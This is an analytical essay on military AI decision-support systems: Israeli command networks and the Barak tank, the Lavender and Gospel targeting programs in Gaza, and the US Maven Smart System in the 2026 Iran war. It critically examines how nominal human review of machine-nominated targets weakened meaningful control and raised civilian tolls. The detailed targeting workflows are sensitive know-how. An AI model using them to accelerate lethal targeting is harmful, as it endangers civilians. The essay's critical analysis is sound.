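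A battalion commander could now request artillery or an air strike by entering the target on a phone or tablet. Tank crews asked about fuel and ammunition by encrypted chat instead of over a crowded radio net. A whole group can read a chat message, which avoids a problem from 2006, when only the two people on a mobile phone call knew what was said. But an officer watching a hillside has to look away to read a chat message, which isn't necessary when listening to a radio.

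Officers' accounts of the time saved differ. Matzliach said that fire support that used to take hours now took minutes. Cohen said that finding targets had gone from days to several hours. A former senior officer who helped design the IDF's digital transformation told The Jerusalem Post that passing on a target used to take tens of minutes. They were probably describing different stages of the process, and none of them cited a measurement.

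Two of the newer functions matter more for oversight than the system's speed. According to Matzliach, AI in the system ensures that commanders receive only the information relevant to them. JNS's *Behind the scenes of the IDF’s war drill* reports that software automates much of the choice of who will fire, with what ammunition, and which weapon would do least harm to nearby civilians. Unlike the screens of 2006, this network gives advice. A commander can question a weapon that the software proposes, but it is much harder to question the filtering because the commander never sees the reports that were held back.

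The battalion's commander, Elad Bitan, said that soldiers with eight months' service had understood the principles after two hours of explanation. Learning this quickly is impressive, but it might also leave an army with gunners who have seldom aimed by hand. Bitan told Arkin that the system had backups, but the article doesn't cover whether crews still practised without the system.

### The network at war in 2026

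In 2026 Israel fought Iran, and Hezbollah in Lebanon, in a campaign it called Operation Roaring Lion. By then the shared picture was available at every level from the General Staff to individual soldiers. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the General Staff's software unit, Matzpen, described three main systems. Maestro gives every branch the same picture, so that a division commander in the north sees an air strike on Iran as the air force reports it. Loham matches the list of targets with the available aircraft, munitions and fuel, and planners use it to build waves of strikes. Gantt-IT keeps the timetable and is meant to stop an aircraft from bombing a place while Israeli troops are there. Officers used to do much of this coordination by telephone.

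Other tools do some of the work of a commander's staff. One called Pkuda ("Order") helps to draft orders and compares them with old ones. Genie, the IDF's internal chatbot, answers questions about orders and missions and summarizes classified documents. The army first saw it as an administrative aid, but built it into its main command systems during the war, and Ynetnews adds that it "even advises commanders on how to manage combat". The article gives no example of such advice or of what a commander did with it. An example would help show whether officers defer to these tools.

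The IDF has also begun to use AI agents, programs that carry out complex, multi-step tasks on their own. A senior military official told Ynetnews, in *Shaping the new battlefield*, that some agents were already working in systems the official did not name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the agents may do without a person's approval. The same official said that strikes on this scale would have been impossible months earlier without automated tools to synchronize hundreds of actions. The claim is credible, and it means that the army could not quickly return to doing the work by hand.

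Claims that these systems save lives come from the people who build, run or sell them. Bashi said that one Tuesday an anti-tank alert reached a soldier at the front within two seconds and saved several troops. The IDF says that upgrades to its warning system have helped to save soldiers in at least two incidents in Lebanon, one of which may be the incident Bashi described. A guided missile fired from a few kilometres away takes several seconds to arrive, so a warning that fast could well let people take cover. Critics should worry least about these uses, because a soldier who obeys a false alarm only takes cover briefly, whereas a commander who follows bad advice from a chatbot may lose a company of soldiers.

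The anonymous former officer who spoke to The Jerusalem Post went much further, saying that at least 5,000 more Israeli soldiers would have died without AI and related technology. This figure deserves no weight. The officer had helped create the systems and offered no calculation, and nobody can know how many soldiers would have died if the army had fought with other equipment.

### The Hoshen plan

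The army intends to go further in the same direction with Hoshen, its plan for 2026 to 2030, which is based on a budget framework of 350 billion shekels over ten years. *IDF unveils plan to prepare for future wars* (Shoval, 2026) lists the plan's principles as readiness for war, a return to full operational fitness, and preparation for future challenges. The Jerusalem Post reported that half of the money is to go towards technology and greater independence in weapons. The army wants AI in every area of its operations, including management, and many more robots, some of which would operate independently of soldiers.

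Israel's five-year military plans have often not been completed. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed disrupted one plan and stopped the next before it began. The Hoshen plan was due to start on 1 April 2026, but Israel was at war with Iran by March. In November the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, was still presenting the plan, along with a new branch for AI and unmanned systems.

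The next version of Tzayad is also coming. In *Elbit to Develop IDF’s Next-Gen “Digital Ground Army” With New AI Features*, Egozi puts Elbit's contracts for the IDF's next generation of digital systems, which include border protection, at more than $100 million. Elbit Systems promises in *One Battlefield One Network* that its software will reduce commanders' mental load by highlighting "what matters". Because the document is sales material, it can't be expected to say much about how the software decides what doesn't matter.

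In December 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'* quoted Zamir as saying that Israel needs "both a large and smart military" and cannot take its technological lead for granted. Strategists in the 1990s, by contrast, hoped that superior technology would spare Israel from wars decided by the size of the opposing forces.

### What the Barak tank does for its crew

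The Barak, the fifth generation of the Merkava, applies the same ideas within a single vehicle. Army Technology's *Israel’s armoured push continues with Barak 5 tank delivery* reported that the first production tanks went to the 52nd Battalion of 401 Armoured Brigade in September 2023. The same brigade crossed Wadi Saluki in 2006.

A tank commander sees best with head and shoulders out of the hatch, but this exposes the commander to snipers. Hasson said the corps lost a company commander and a platoon commander this way in 2014, and he expected the Barak to solve the problem. Cameras and sensors all around the tank feed Elbit's Iron Vision helmet, which projects the outside view onto the commander's visor, overlaid with combat data, so the crew can fight with the hatches closed.

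The Barak tank uses AI mainly to recognise targets. According to EDR Magazine's *Israel starts delivering the 5th Gen Merkava Barak tank*, algorithms find possible targets in every direction, classify them and rank the most interesting. The tank then simplifies this information for the crew, because a person can take in only so much. This account and the description of the helmet in Globes' *Israel's 5G Merkava tank proves itself in Gaza* together show a fairly clear division of labour between the tank and its crew.

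| Task | In an older tank | In the Barak |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the surroundings | The crew scan one direction at a time | Sensors watch all directions all the time |
| Recognizing and ranking targets | The crew do it by eye | Algorithms propose a class and a priority |
| Matching reports of the same target | The crew compare what they see | Software merges the duplicates |
| Turning a sight or weapon towards something | The commander steers it or directs the gunner | It follows the commander's gaze at the push of a button |
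| Confirming the target | The commander or gunner | The commander or gunner |

Hasson wanted his automatic firing button to change what the last row describes. "You cannot accomplish that with a man in the loop," he said in 2017. EDR Magazine reports that the finished tank still requires a person to identify the target before the crew engage it.

Hasson's argument was also weaker than it sounded. The 30 seconds he allowed the tank would be a long time for a gunner who already knows where to shoot. Crews are slow mainly because they have to find a missile team that appears only briefly, and the Barak's sensors are supposed to do that for them. Once the sensors have found the team, a person needs perhaps a few seconds to confirm the target. That delay might sometimes let the enemy escape, but it is also the only chance to notice that the figure in the window is a child. Hasson himself said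 that crews could identify a tank from five kilometres but found a human target much more difficult. This difficulty justifies better sensors but is a poor reason to let the tank fire by itself.

Confirming a target may not amount to meaningful human control. The software has already found, labelled and ranked the target, and the person confirming it is probably under fire. The published descriptions do not include error rates or how often crews reject the proposed targets.

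Evidence of the Barak's performance in combat is limited. Globes reported in December 2023 that the tank had been effective in Gaza and had kept Israeli casualties to a minimum, but the article relied heavily on the head of the defence ministry directorate that develops the Barak. The army had one company of Baraks in Gaza at the time, about ten tanks, which is too few to explain low casualties across a whole force. The article also gives much of the credit to Trophy, a system that shoots down incoming missiles and had been in service for about 13 years.

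The ministry has now begun to design a successor. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals initiative to completely redesign tank* quotes Brigadier General Shai Amiel, the directorate's current head, adapting the Armored Corps motto: "The human inside the vehicle will prevail, and the robots will assist him." He was talking about an upgraded troop carrier, but the principle evidently applies to all armoured vehicles.

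### Near the front, looking at a screen

Portable screens remove one reason for commanders to stay in the rear, which is access to information. They might also have helped at Wadi Saluki. A map of every Israeli position could have shown the division's commander that the infantry were in a few buildings and not on the slopes above the tanks. It could also have given Northern Command the locations it needed before it would risk firing artillery. The map would not have shown Hezbollah's missile teams, which were hidden indoors.

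But a commander who sits in a closed carrier and studies a touch screen sees little more of the battle than one in a bunker. Being close helps because the commander can get out, look at the ground and talk to an exhausted company commander, and time spent on the screen leaves less time for this. Hasson, who expected commanders to "live and operate in a technological environment", himself asked how they would make decisions in it and called that "a very serious question".

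An undated opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that AI can free commanders' attention by sorting information, leaving people to weigh risks and use their judgment. But the article also expects commanders to make decisions "under increasingly compressed decision cycles". If the army uses the time it saves to fight faster, its commanders will have no more time to think than they had before.

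On balance, the network makes command presence easier but does little to bring it about. A stronger conclusion would require records of where commanders spent their time, and what they did there, before and after their units received the system. The published accounts consist of interviews and exercises, so the suspicion that commanders are now just as distracted at the front as they were in the rear is also unproven.

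Israeli generals Ortal and Yadai wrote in *Decentralizing the Israel Defense Forces* (August 2023) that the IDF was never meant to be commanded directly from Tel Aviv, but that its reliance on air power and centrally processed intelligence had pulled command there. They added that ground forces had become so dependent on that support that even small defensive actions were difficult without coordination from headquarters, and that the culture of mission command was "diminishing".

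The two generals were criticising their own institution, which makes their testimony more credible than a project manager's praise, but they were also arguing for a reform they favoured. They wanted brigades and divisions to have their own drones, data processing and missiles so that commanders on the ground could "take back control", so they were not condemning networks as such. The link that JNS describes between a battalion headquarters and fighter jets gives them only part of what they wanted, because it cuts out the relay stations but leaves the battalion dependent on the air force.

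### "Detached from the field"

After the Hamas attack, Siboni, a retired colonel, and Winner, a reserve brigadier general, repeated the accusation of 2006. They write that senior commanders became detached from the field and dependent on technology and legal advisers, and they blame overdependence on technology for failures in intelligence, the border barrier, defence and attack. Siboni had made part of this case ten years after the Lebanon war in *The IDF*, which credited the army with clearer command arrangements and better training but named "the addiction to technology" as the one major area without significant change. The two essays are therefore better treated as one critic's consistent view than as separate confirmations of it.

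The later essay is a broad political argument that also blames American aid, gender policy and a foundation that sends officers to Harvard. It gives no example of a commander who stayed at a screen when the troops needed a visit. Its most concrete example of bad planning is the army's decision to put the headquarters of the Gaza Division and two of its brigades together in one unfortified base near the border, which left those commanders close to the fighting on 7 October rather than too far from it.

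The IDF does not seem to have answered the essay directly. Zamir's speech to the General Staff and brigade commanders in November 2026 comes closest to an opposing view. He told them that commanders who cannot make full use of technology "will not succeed in carrying out their missions", according to The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION*. He may be right, but an officer can use the tools well and still seldom visit the troops.

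Ynetnews reports that some people inside the IDF also worry about overreliance on AI. The army's standard response to ethical concerns is that a human, not AI, always makes the final decision to open fire. That addresses the fear of autonomous weapons but not overreliance, which concerns how carefully the human decides. Ynetnews puts the pace of the 2026 campaign at more than 15,000 targets in 15 days.

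Despite claims about lives saved, the former digital officer conceded more than the serving ones have, telling The Jerusalem Post that "you cannot disqualify the knowledge and experience of troops". The newspaper added that the military had put technology ahead of troops during the officer's last post, and that before 7 October the military ignored junior officers who warned of the threat across the border.

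## Human approval of machine-generated targets in Gaza

The war in Gaza was the hardest test of the IDF's assurance that a human always makes the final decision. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the territory, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign that hit 15,000 targets in its first 35 days. Two programs helped to find them. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings, and Lavender deals with people. Both are decision-support systems, since neither can launch an attack. The dispute is over how much of the decision was left to the people who used them.

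### From surveillance data to a target

Washington Post reporters found, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that the Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the "target bank", a store of coordinates ready for attack. A recommendation based on the fabric is fairly easy to check, because the analyst can see in the photograph whether the fabric is there.

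Lavender's suggestions are harder to check because a photograph cannot show whether someone belongs to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool closely related to it, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the program data on people the army already considers militants and unclassified data on everyone else. The program works out which characteristics are typical of the people labelled militants and scores others by how closely they match. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or frequently changing phones or addresses may raise a person's score. In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, legal researcher Woodcock and computer scientist Rehak (2026) say the scores range from 1 to 100. Anyone who scores above a threshold that officers choose becomes a possible target.

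In a war, many civilians change phones and addresses too. The developers also have no set of confirmed civilians to test the program on, so they cannot tell from the training data how often it flags civilians. To find out, they have to manually investigate a sample of the people it has flagged.

People influence the result long before anyone approves a strike, by deciding who counts as a militant in the training data and setting the threshold. An analyst is then supposed to examine each name, other staff locate the person and estimate how many civilians are nearby, and a commander decides whether to attack. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts officers when a marked person arrives at a particular place, often the family home.

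### Twenty seconds for each name

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) quotes six Israeli intelligence officers who worked with these tools during the war. The article appeared in +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. The AI Incident Database, an archive of reported harms from AI, reproduces most of it.

According to these officers, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes in earlier wars, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October, the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, including junior members, whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence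 behind them. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to hear whether the target had a man's voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. B. felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He did dozens of these checks a day. Even 90 would have taken only half an hour, so lack of time does not fully explain why they were so short. The rules did not require more, and B.'s superiors were shouting for more targets. He said that on days when there were too few, they attacked at a lower threshold.

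The 10% error rate is less reliable than it looks. It applies only to the threshold at the time of the check. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the share of errors probably rose whenever officers lowered it. One source said the training data for "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, and checkers who used the same loose definition would have counted some civilians as correct results. Checking names could also miss what B. considered the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Sampling error is the smallest problem, since with 300 people in the sample, chance would move the result by only about three percentage points either way.

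Israel's estimate of Hamas's size is another reason for doubt. It was about 30,000 members, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine's November 2023 report on the Gospel. If 90% of the 37,000 marked people were militants, Lavender had found more than 33,000 of them. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covers, could account for the difference, but only if the program had found the great majority of both groups. More likely, the list at its longest was less accurate than the sample or used a wider definition of a militant.

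All six officers are anonymous, understandably, since describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Several describe their own part in the killing and some defend it, which makes them more believable. But they disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved the lists. Another said that it was only some weeks later that the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. People in different units may have seen different things, but their accounts do not establish how long the practice lasted.

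### The IDF's reply

The IDF immediately rejected the report and denied that it used any AI system that tries "to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (quoted in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, Sharma, 2024). In a fuller reply, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that helps analysts compare existing intelligence, not as a list of people it may attack. It says that an analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion and that an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the civilian harm expected from that attack.

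The IDF's account is evidence of what its rules require. It is weaker evidence of what officers did, because it includes no records such as how many suggestions analysts rejected or how long they spent on each. Abraham's sources claim that analysts almost stopped examining targets independently when the targets were junior militants. They do not deny that a commander approved strikes or that someone estimated the civilian harm.

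The IDF's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with what its own officers said before the controversy. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. He described ranking people and choosing a threshold, but emphasized that humans make the decisions. The IDF has also changed its description of the Gospel. In November 2023, its spokesperson praised the program for using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", whereas the IDF now writes that the tools do not generate targets on their own. Officers proud of the technology may have exaggerated, but the lecture is difficult to dismiss as a boast because it explained the method.

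### What later reporting settled

The Washington Post investigation is the best independent check. It drew on more than a dozen people and on internal documents, and it also covers a dispute over whether AI had weakened Israeli intelligence work. The NZ Herald version reports that the army used to require two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. In the Gaza Division, some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the predictions. At certain times, the only requirement was that the target was male.

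These findings support the core of Abraham's report but suggest that B.'s experience was not universal. Many analysts had to vet the recommendations, and their reviews took between three minutes and five hours, at least nine times as long as B.'s.

In September 2026 Abraham and Szor presented their new film, *‘NAZA’* (2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to the NAZA Documentary website, 24 intelligence officers testify in it. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the IDF denied letting AI select targets or approving a strike that risked 500 civilian deaths. The IDF also objected that the witnesses were anonymous, uncorroborated and junior, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts,'* (2026). Junior intelligence staff are well placed to know how long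 a check took, though they may not know what a commander considered afterwards. The film adds many witnesses, but Abraham also wrote the 2024 article, so the film is less independent of it than the Washington Post's work is.

Academic research has added more analysis than new evidence. Rehak, for example, relies on the journalists' account of what data Lavender uses. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is difficult to identify the precise role of such software in a particular attack without privileged access. Outsiders therefore usually cannot show that Lavender had marked someone in a particular destroyed house.

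Nobody now disputes that both programs exist, and Lavender, or something close to it, very likely scores people by their resemblance to known militants. Two separate news investigations support the claim that human reviewers sometimes checked only the target's sex. The error rate and the figure of 37,000 still depend on Abraham's sources.

If those sources are right, automation bias is a poor name for what happened, because these officers had permission not to look for evidence that the machine was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 study of automation bias, similarly attributes the way the army used Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. The army had a human in the loop but not meaningful human control, mainly because of its own policy.

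### A thousand nominations

The value of a human check depends on how many of the machine's mistakes it catches. Suppose Lavender nominates 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants, which matches the reported error rate. The catch rates in the table below are illustrative, since no one has published real ones. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct nomination.

| Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets removed | Wrong targets left | Wrong targets as a share of the final list |
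|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

The kind of check matters at least as much as its length. If 10 of the 100 mistaken nominations were women, a reviewer who listened only for a man's voice would catch those 10 and miss the other 90, however long the review lasted (the top row of the table). For example, the reviewer would miss a militant's brother who was using the militant's phone. Catching him requires evidence that does not come from the phone, such as a photograph or a human source, because an analyst who rechecks the data that misled the program is likely to make the same mistake.

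Reviewers also need to know where a finding came from. According to the Washington Post's sources, analysts could open a prediction and see the information behind it, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who wanted to be stricter with machine-generated targets could not have told which ones they were.

Pressure for results also lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. A source from the IDF's target-production unit told +972 Magazine that the staff felt judged by the number of targets they produced. An officer judged this way lowers their own count by rejecting a name and may never hear about a mistaken approval. High expected accuracy probably makes reviewers miss more errors, because a reviewer who knows that nine names in ten are correct has little reason to suspect the next one.

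The army may well have had enough people to review each name more carefully. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If only 100 of them had reviewed names, spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 would have taken about 62 hours per person, or roughly a week of long shifts. Ten minutes is far too short to build a full case against someone, but it might be enough to notice that a man shared a militant's name but was a different person.

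An army could measure how often its reviewers catch wrong targets by putting names it knows are wrong into the queue, well before any strike, and counting how many the reviewers reject. A commander would learn more about human control from this test than from the number of signatures on a form.

### When every strike is lawful

Better checking would not remove every danger. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, considers what happens when the target nominations are correct. Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, doubts the usual claims about automation bias, partly because an experiment with two colleagues found none. Shereshevsky makes the argument about scale in a separate article with Yuval Shany, another legal scholar.

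The laws of war do not oblige an army to strike every lawful target, and armies leave many alone. They may have moral objections, see little benefit in an attack, or be unable to find and hit so many targets. Software removes much of that last limit. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day. An army with the faster system can come much closer to making every attack the law allows, and Shereshevsky and Shany fear that this will erode what they call the principle of restraint.

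The rule of proportionality does not limit the total number of civilians killed across many strikes. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders apply it to one attack at a time. If every strike killed two civilians and each commander rightly judged this to be proportionate, a hundred strikes a year would kill 200 civilians, while 50 a day would kill more than 36,000 a year. Each decision would be just as lawful at the higher rate, and no one would have had to approve the total.

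Shereshevsky presents this as theory, but the figures +972 Magazine collected on Israel's campaigns in Gaza allow a rough test of it.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, opening period | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The theory fits the reported target numbers. Intelligence officers told the magazine that in 2014 and 2021, the air force ran out of targets with military value after a few weeks or less at 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 it kept up a much higher rate for longer. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day in 2021.

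But Israel was bombing even faster at the start of the 2023 war. It hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, and about half of them were what the army calls power targets, such as high-rises and public buildings. According to the Washington Post, the army began with a target bank built up over years and turned to the Gospel when the bank ran low. Software had probably contributed to that bank too, but it seems to have done more to sustain the bombing than to start it.

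Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the government wanted more destruction than the old procedures could deliver, and that AI made up the difference. He cites a press account of a cabinet discussion held about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Told the army did not have that many approved targets, he answered, "I don't care about targets," and demanded that it bring down buildings. The account shows that a shortage of approved targets could still restrain the army, but it also suggests that the government might have bombed widely without the software. Shereshevsky leaves open how much difference the software's absence would make.

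Gaza is also an awkward test of Shereshevsky's argument because the argument assumes that each strike is lawful, whereas Abraham's sources describe strikes without a proper check of the target or any individual judgment of proportionality. If the sources are right, much of the harm came from breaking existing rules, and new rules would help only if the army obeyed them.

One remedy that Shereshevsky and Shany discuss is to presume a software-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Lawyers would have to define a high-value target, and an enemy might hide more fighters among civilians. Still, B.'s testimony offers some support for a fixed limit. When the army lowered the number of civilians it would accept in a strike on a junior militant from 15 to five, B. said, it became very difficult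 to attack because his unit could not bomb a house with the whole family at home.

### Fewer deaths per strike, more strikes

The IDF disputes its critics' fears, telling the Washington Post that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage". This is possible, because an analyst who can see all the intelligence on a house is more likely to notice that the militant has moved out. The London think tank RUSI accepts in principle that machine learning could make analysts' decisions much more accurate, but its paper *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Even B. trusted a statistical system more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

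However, some of the software meant to protect civilians was crude. One soldier told the Washington Post that his unit used a program before bombing about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided this by the usual population. If the result was 25% or less, a green light meant that the building could go to a commander for a decision. But a building can still be full when three-quarters of the district's residents have left. The estimate could also be too low, because young children have no phones and, as Human Rights Watch points out, Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, which made it hard to keep phones charged.

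Accuracy in choosing targets may also matter less than the number of bystanders an army is willing to kill. Abraham's sources said the limit in the first weeks of the war was 15 or 20 bystanders for a junior militant. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, said that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. A limit of 15 would allow a thousand strikes to kill up to 15,000 bystanders. If 100 of those strikes were mistaken, reviewers who cancelled all of them would lower that maximum by a tenth, whereas a limit of five would lower it by two-thirds. The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category and says it assesses each one individually.

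The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities, civilian deaths per strike and total civilian deaths. Software that halved the civilian deaths in an average strike would still double the total if it allowed four times as many strikes. The overall death toll cannot show whether this happened. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, but it does not separate civilians from fighters, and the army had loosened its limits on civilian harm when it expanded its use of the software. A fair test would compare strikes on targets the software suggested with strikes made under the same limit on targets analysts found without it. Only the IDF is likely to have those records, and it does not seem to have released them.

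## The US Maven Smart System and the speed of targeting

In Gaza, Israel used separate programs to suggest buildings and people as targets. The US military does much of this work on one platform, the Maven Smart System, which covers every step from the first sight of a possible target to the order to strike it. On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets with its help. The rates reported from the war are well below the 1,000 target recommendations an hour that later accounts often attribute to Maven, a rate at which no reviewer could check them properly. That figure began as an army's hope for how many decisions people could make in an hour.

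### From a white dot to a map of the war

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a way to search drone video. US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more than analysts could watch. Some of the footage was never viewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, won approval for it with a simple demonstration. According to Lawfare's review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

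The early versions worked badly. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Manson describes their first trial in Somalia. The software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labelled everything. Analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again after the project sent someone to work alongside them, and some sceptics changed their minds when the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no one had noticed.

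Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Cukor then asked Palantir to build a digital map on which an officer could click a dot to get coordinates for a strike. The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images and passed its position to a Marine missile unit. Passing on the target took 743 minutes. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* that it took less than one minute by August 2024.

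The war in Ukraine was Maven's first large test. Bateman and Manson (2026) recount in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that in 2022 US staff had their algorithms retrained overnight to recognize tanks in snow. The staff passed what they found to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a term they chose because it fell just short of the legal definition of a target.

Every US combatant command now has the Maven Smart System, and NATO allies use it too. Each combatant command runs American operations in a region or a field such as space. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months.

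### What happens to a target

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher outside an Iranian town. A computer-vision model finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the user's map. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, this map combined 179 sources of data in 2024. An analyst checks the label. The staff then have to determine the launcher's exact position, decide whether it is a lawful target and rank it against others. The software proposes aircraft or missiles for the strike and compares them by distance, fuel and time to the target. The strike request goes up the chain of command for approval. The user can then send the order from the same screen and watch the result.

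In a planned campaign, much of this happens well in advance. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarizing other reporting in *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, describes a Central Command database of thousands of potential targets, along with lists of schools, hospitals and other places that US forces must not hit. A specialist matches a munition to each target, and planners assign the aircraft about two days ahead. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI cuts processes from hours or days to seconds. That is probably true of single steps, such as searching images or comparing aircraft, but it doesn't mean that a target normally goes from discovery to destruction in seconds.

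Manson found that people had a part at six points in the decision cycle Maven's developers used. Software had taken over three of these and reduced the person to a supervisor at a fourth. Her count dates from 2023 and 2024, so people may have a part at fewer points now. The commander still made the final decision to strike, which fits Cooper's assurance, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That assurance would remain true even if software took over every earlier step.

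Large language models arrived later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, to classified networks. Language models let an officer question the system in ordinary English, ask for possible courses of action, or look for patterns across thousands of detections. Manson says that they speed up decisions but do not find the targets in the images. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, seem to give Claude a larger role. They said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts could be right if other software and older intelligence supplied the possible targets and Claude helped to sort them.

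### The war with Iran

The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Central Command told Bloomberg that it was using AI tools to manage data. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported more than 2,000 targets by 5 March. Six days later, DefenseScoop reported Cooper's figure of more than 5,500. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports more than 13,000 by 9 April, or about 320 a day.

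Central Command did not name Maven, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, did so under oath. He stated in a court filing that the system had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, as eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports. Stanley gave some of the credit to a version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, but that claim needs more caution. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) explains that the government filed the statement to help defeat a lawsuit against a Musk-owned power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, so the government had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Press reports from the first days of the war describe Claude in that role, and CSIS writes that Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language features to date. The Pentagon was already trying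 to replace Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.

It is harder to say how many of these strikes the US could have made without Maven. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Yet Cooper described the opening attack as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, which was conducted without Maven. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile unless CSIS means what a staff of a given size could do. Manson cautions that the first day's total may not have been due to AI at all. Central Command could draw on its database, much as the Israeli air force began the Gaza war with a bank of stored targets. Software like Maven should matter more later, when the prepared list runs short and the remaining targets are mobile.

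A popular claim about staffing has also changed as it has been repeated. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that about 20 people using Maven in exercises had matched the performance of a targeting cell that drew on more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. Ynet's *The first AI war?*, citing The Times of London, reported in 2026 that 20 people were doing this work in the war with Iran. An exercise against practice targets omits much of the work of a real staff, including accounting for civilian movement and enemy deception.

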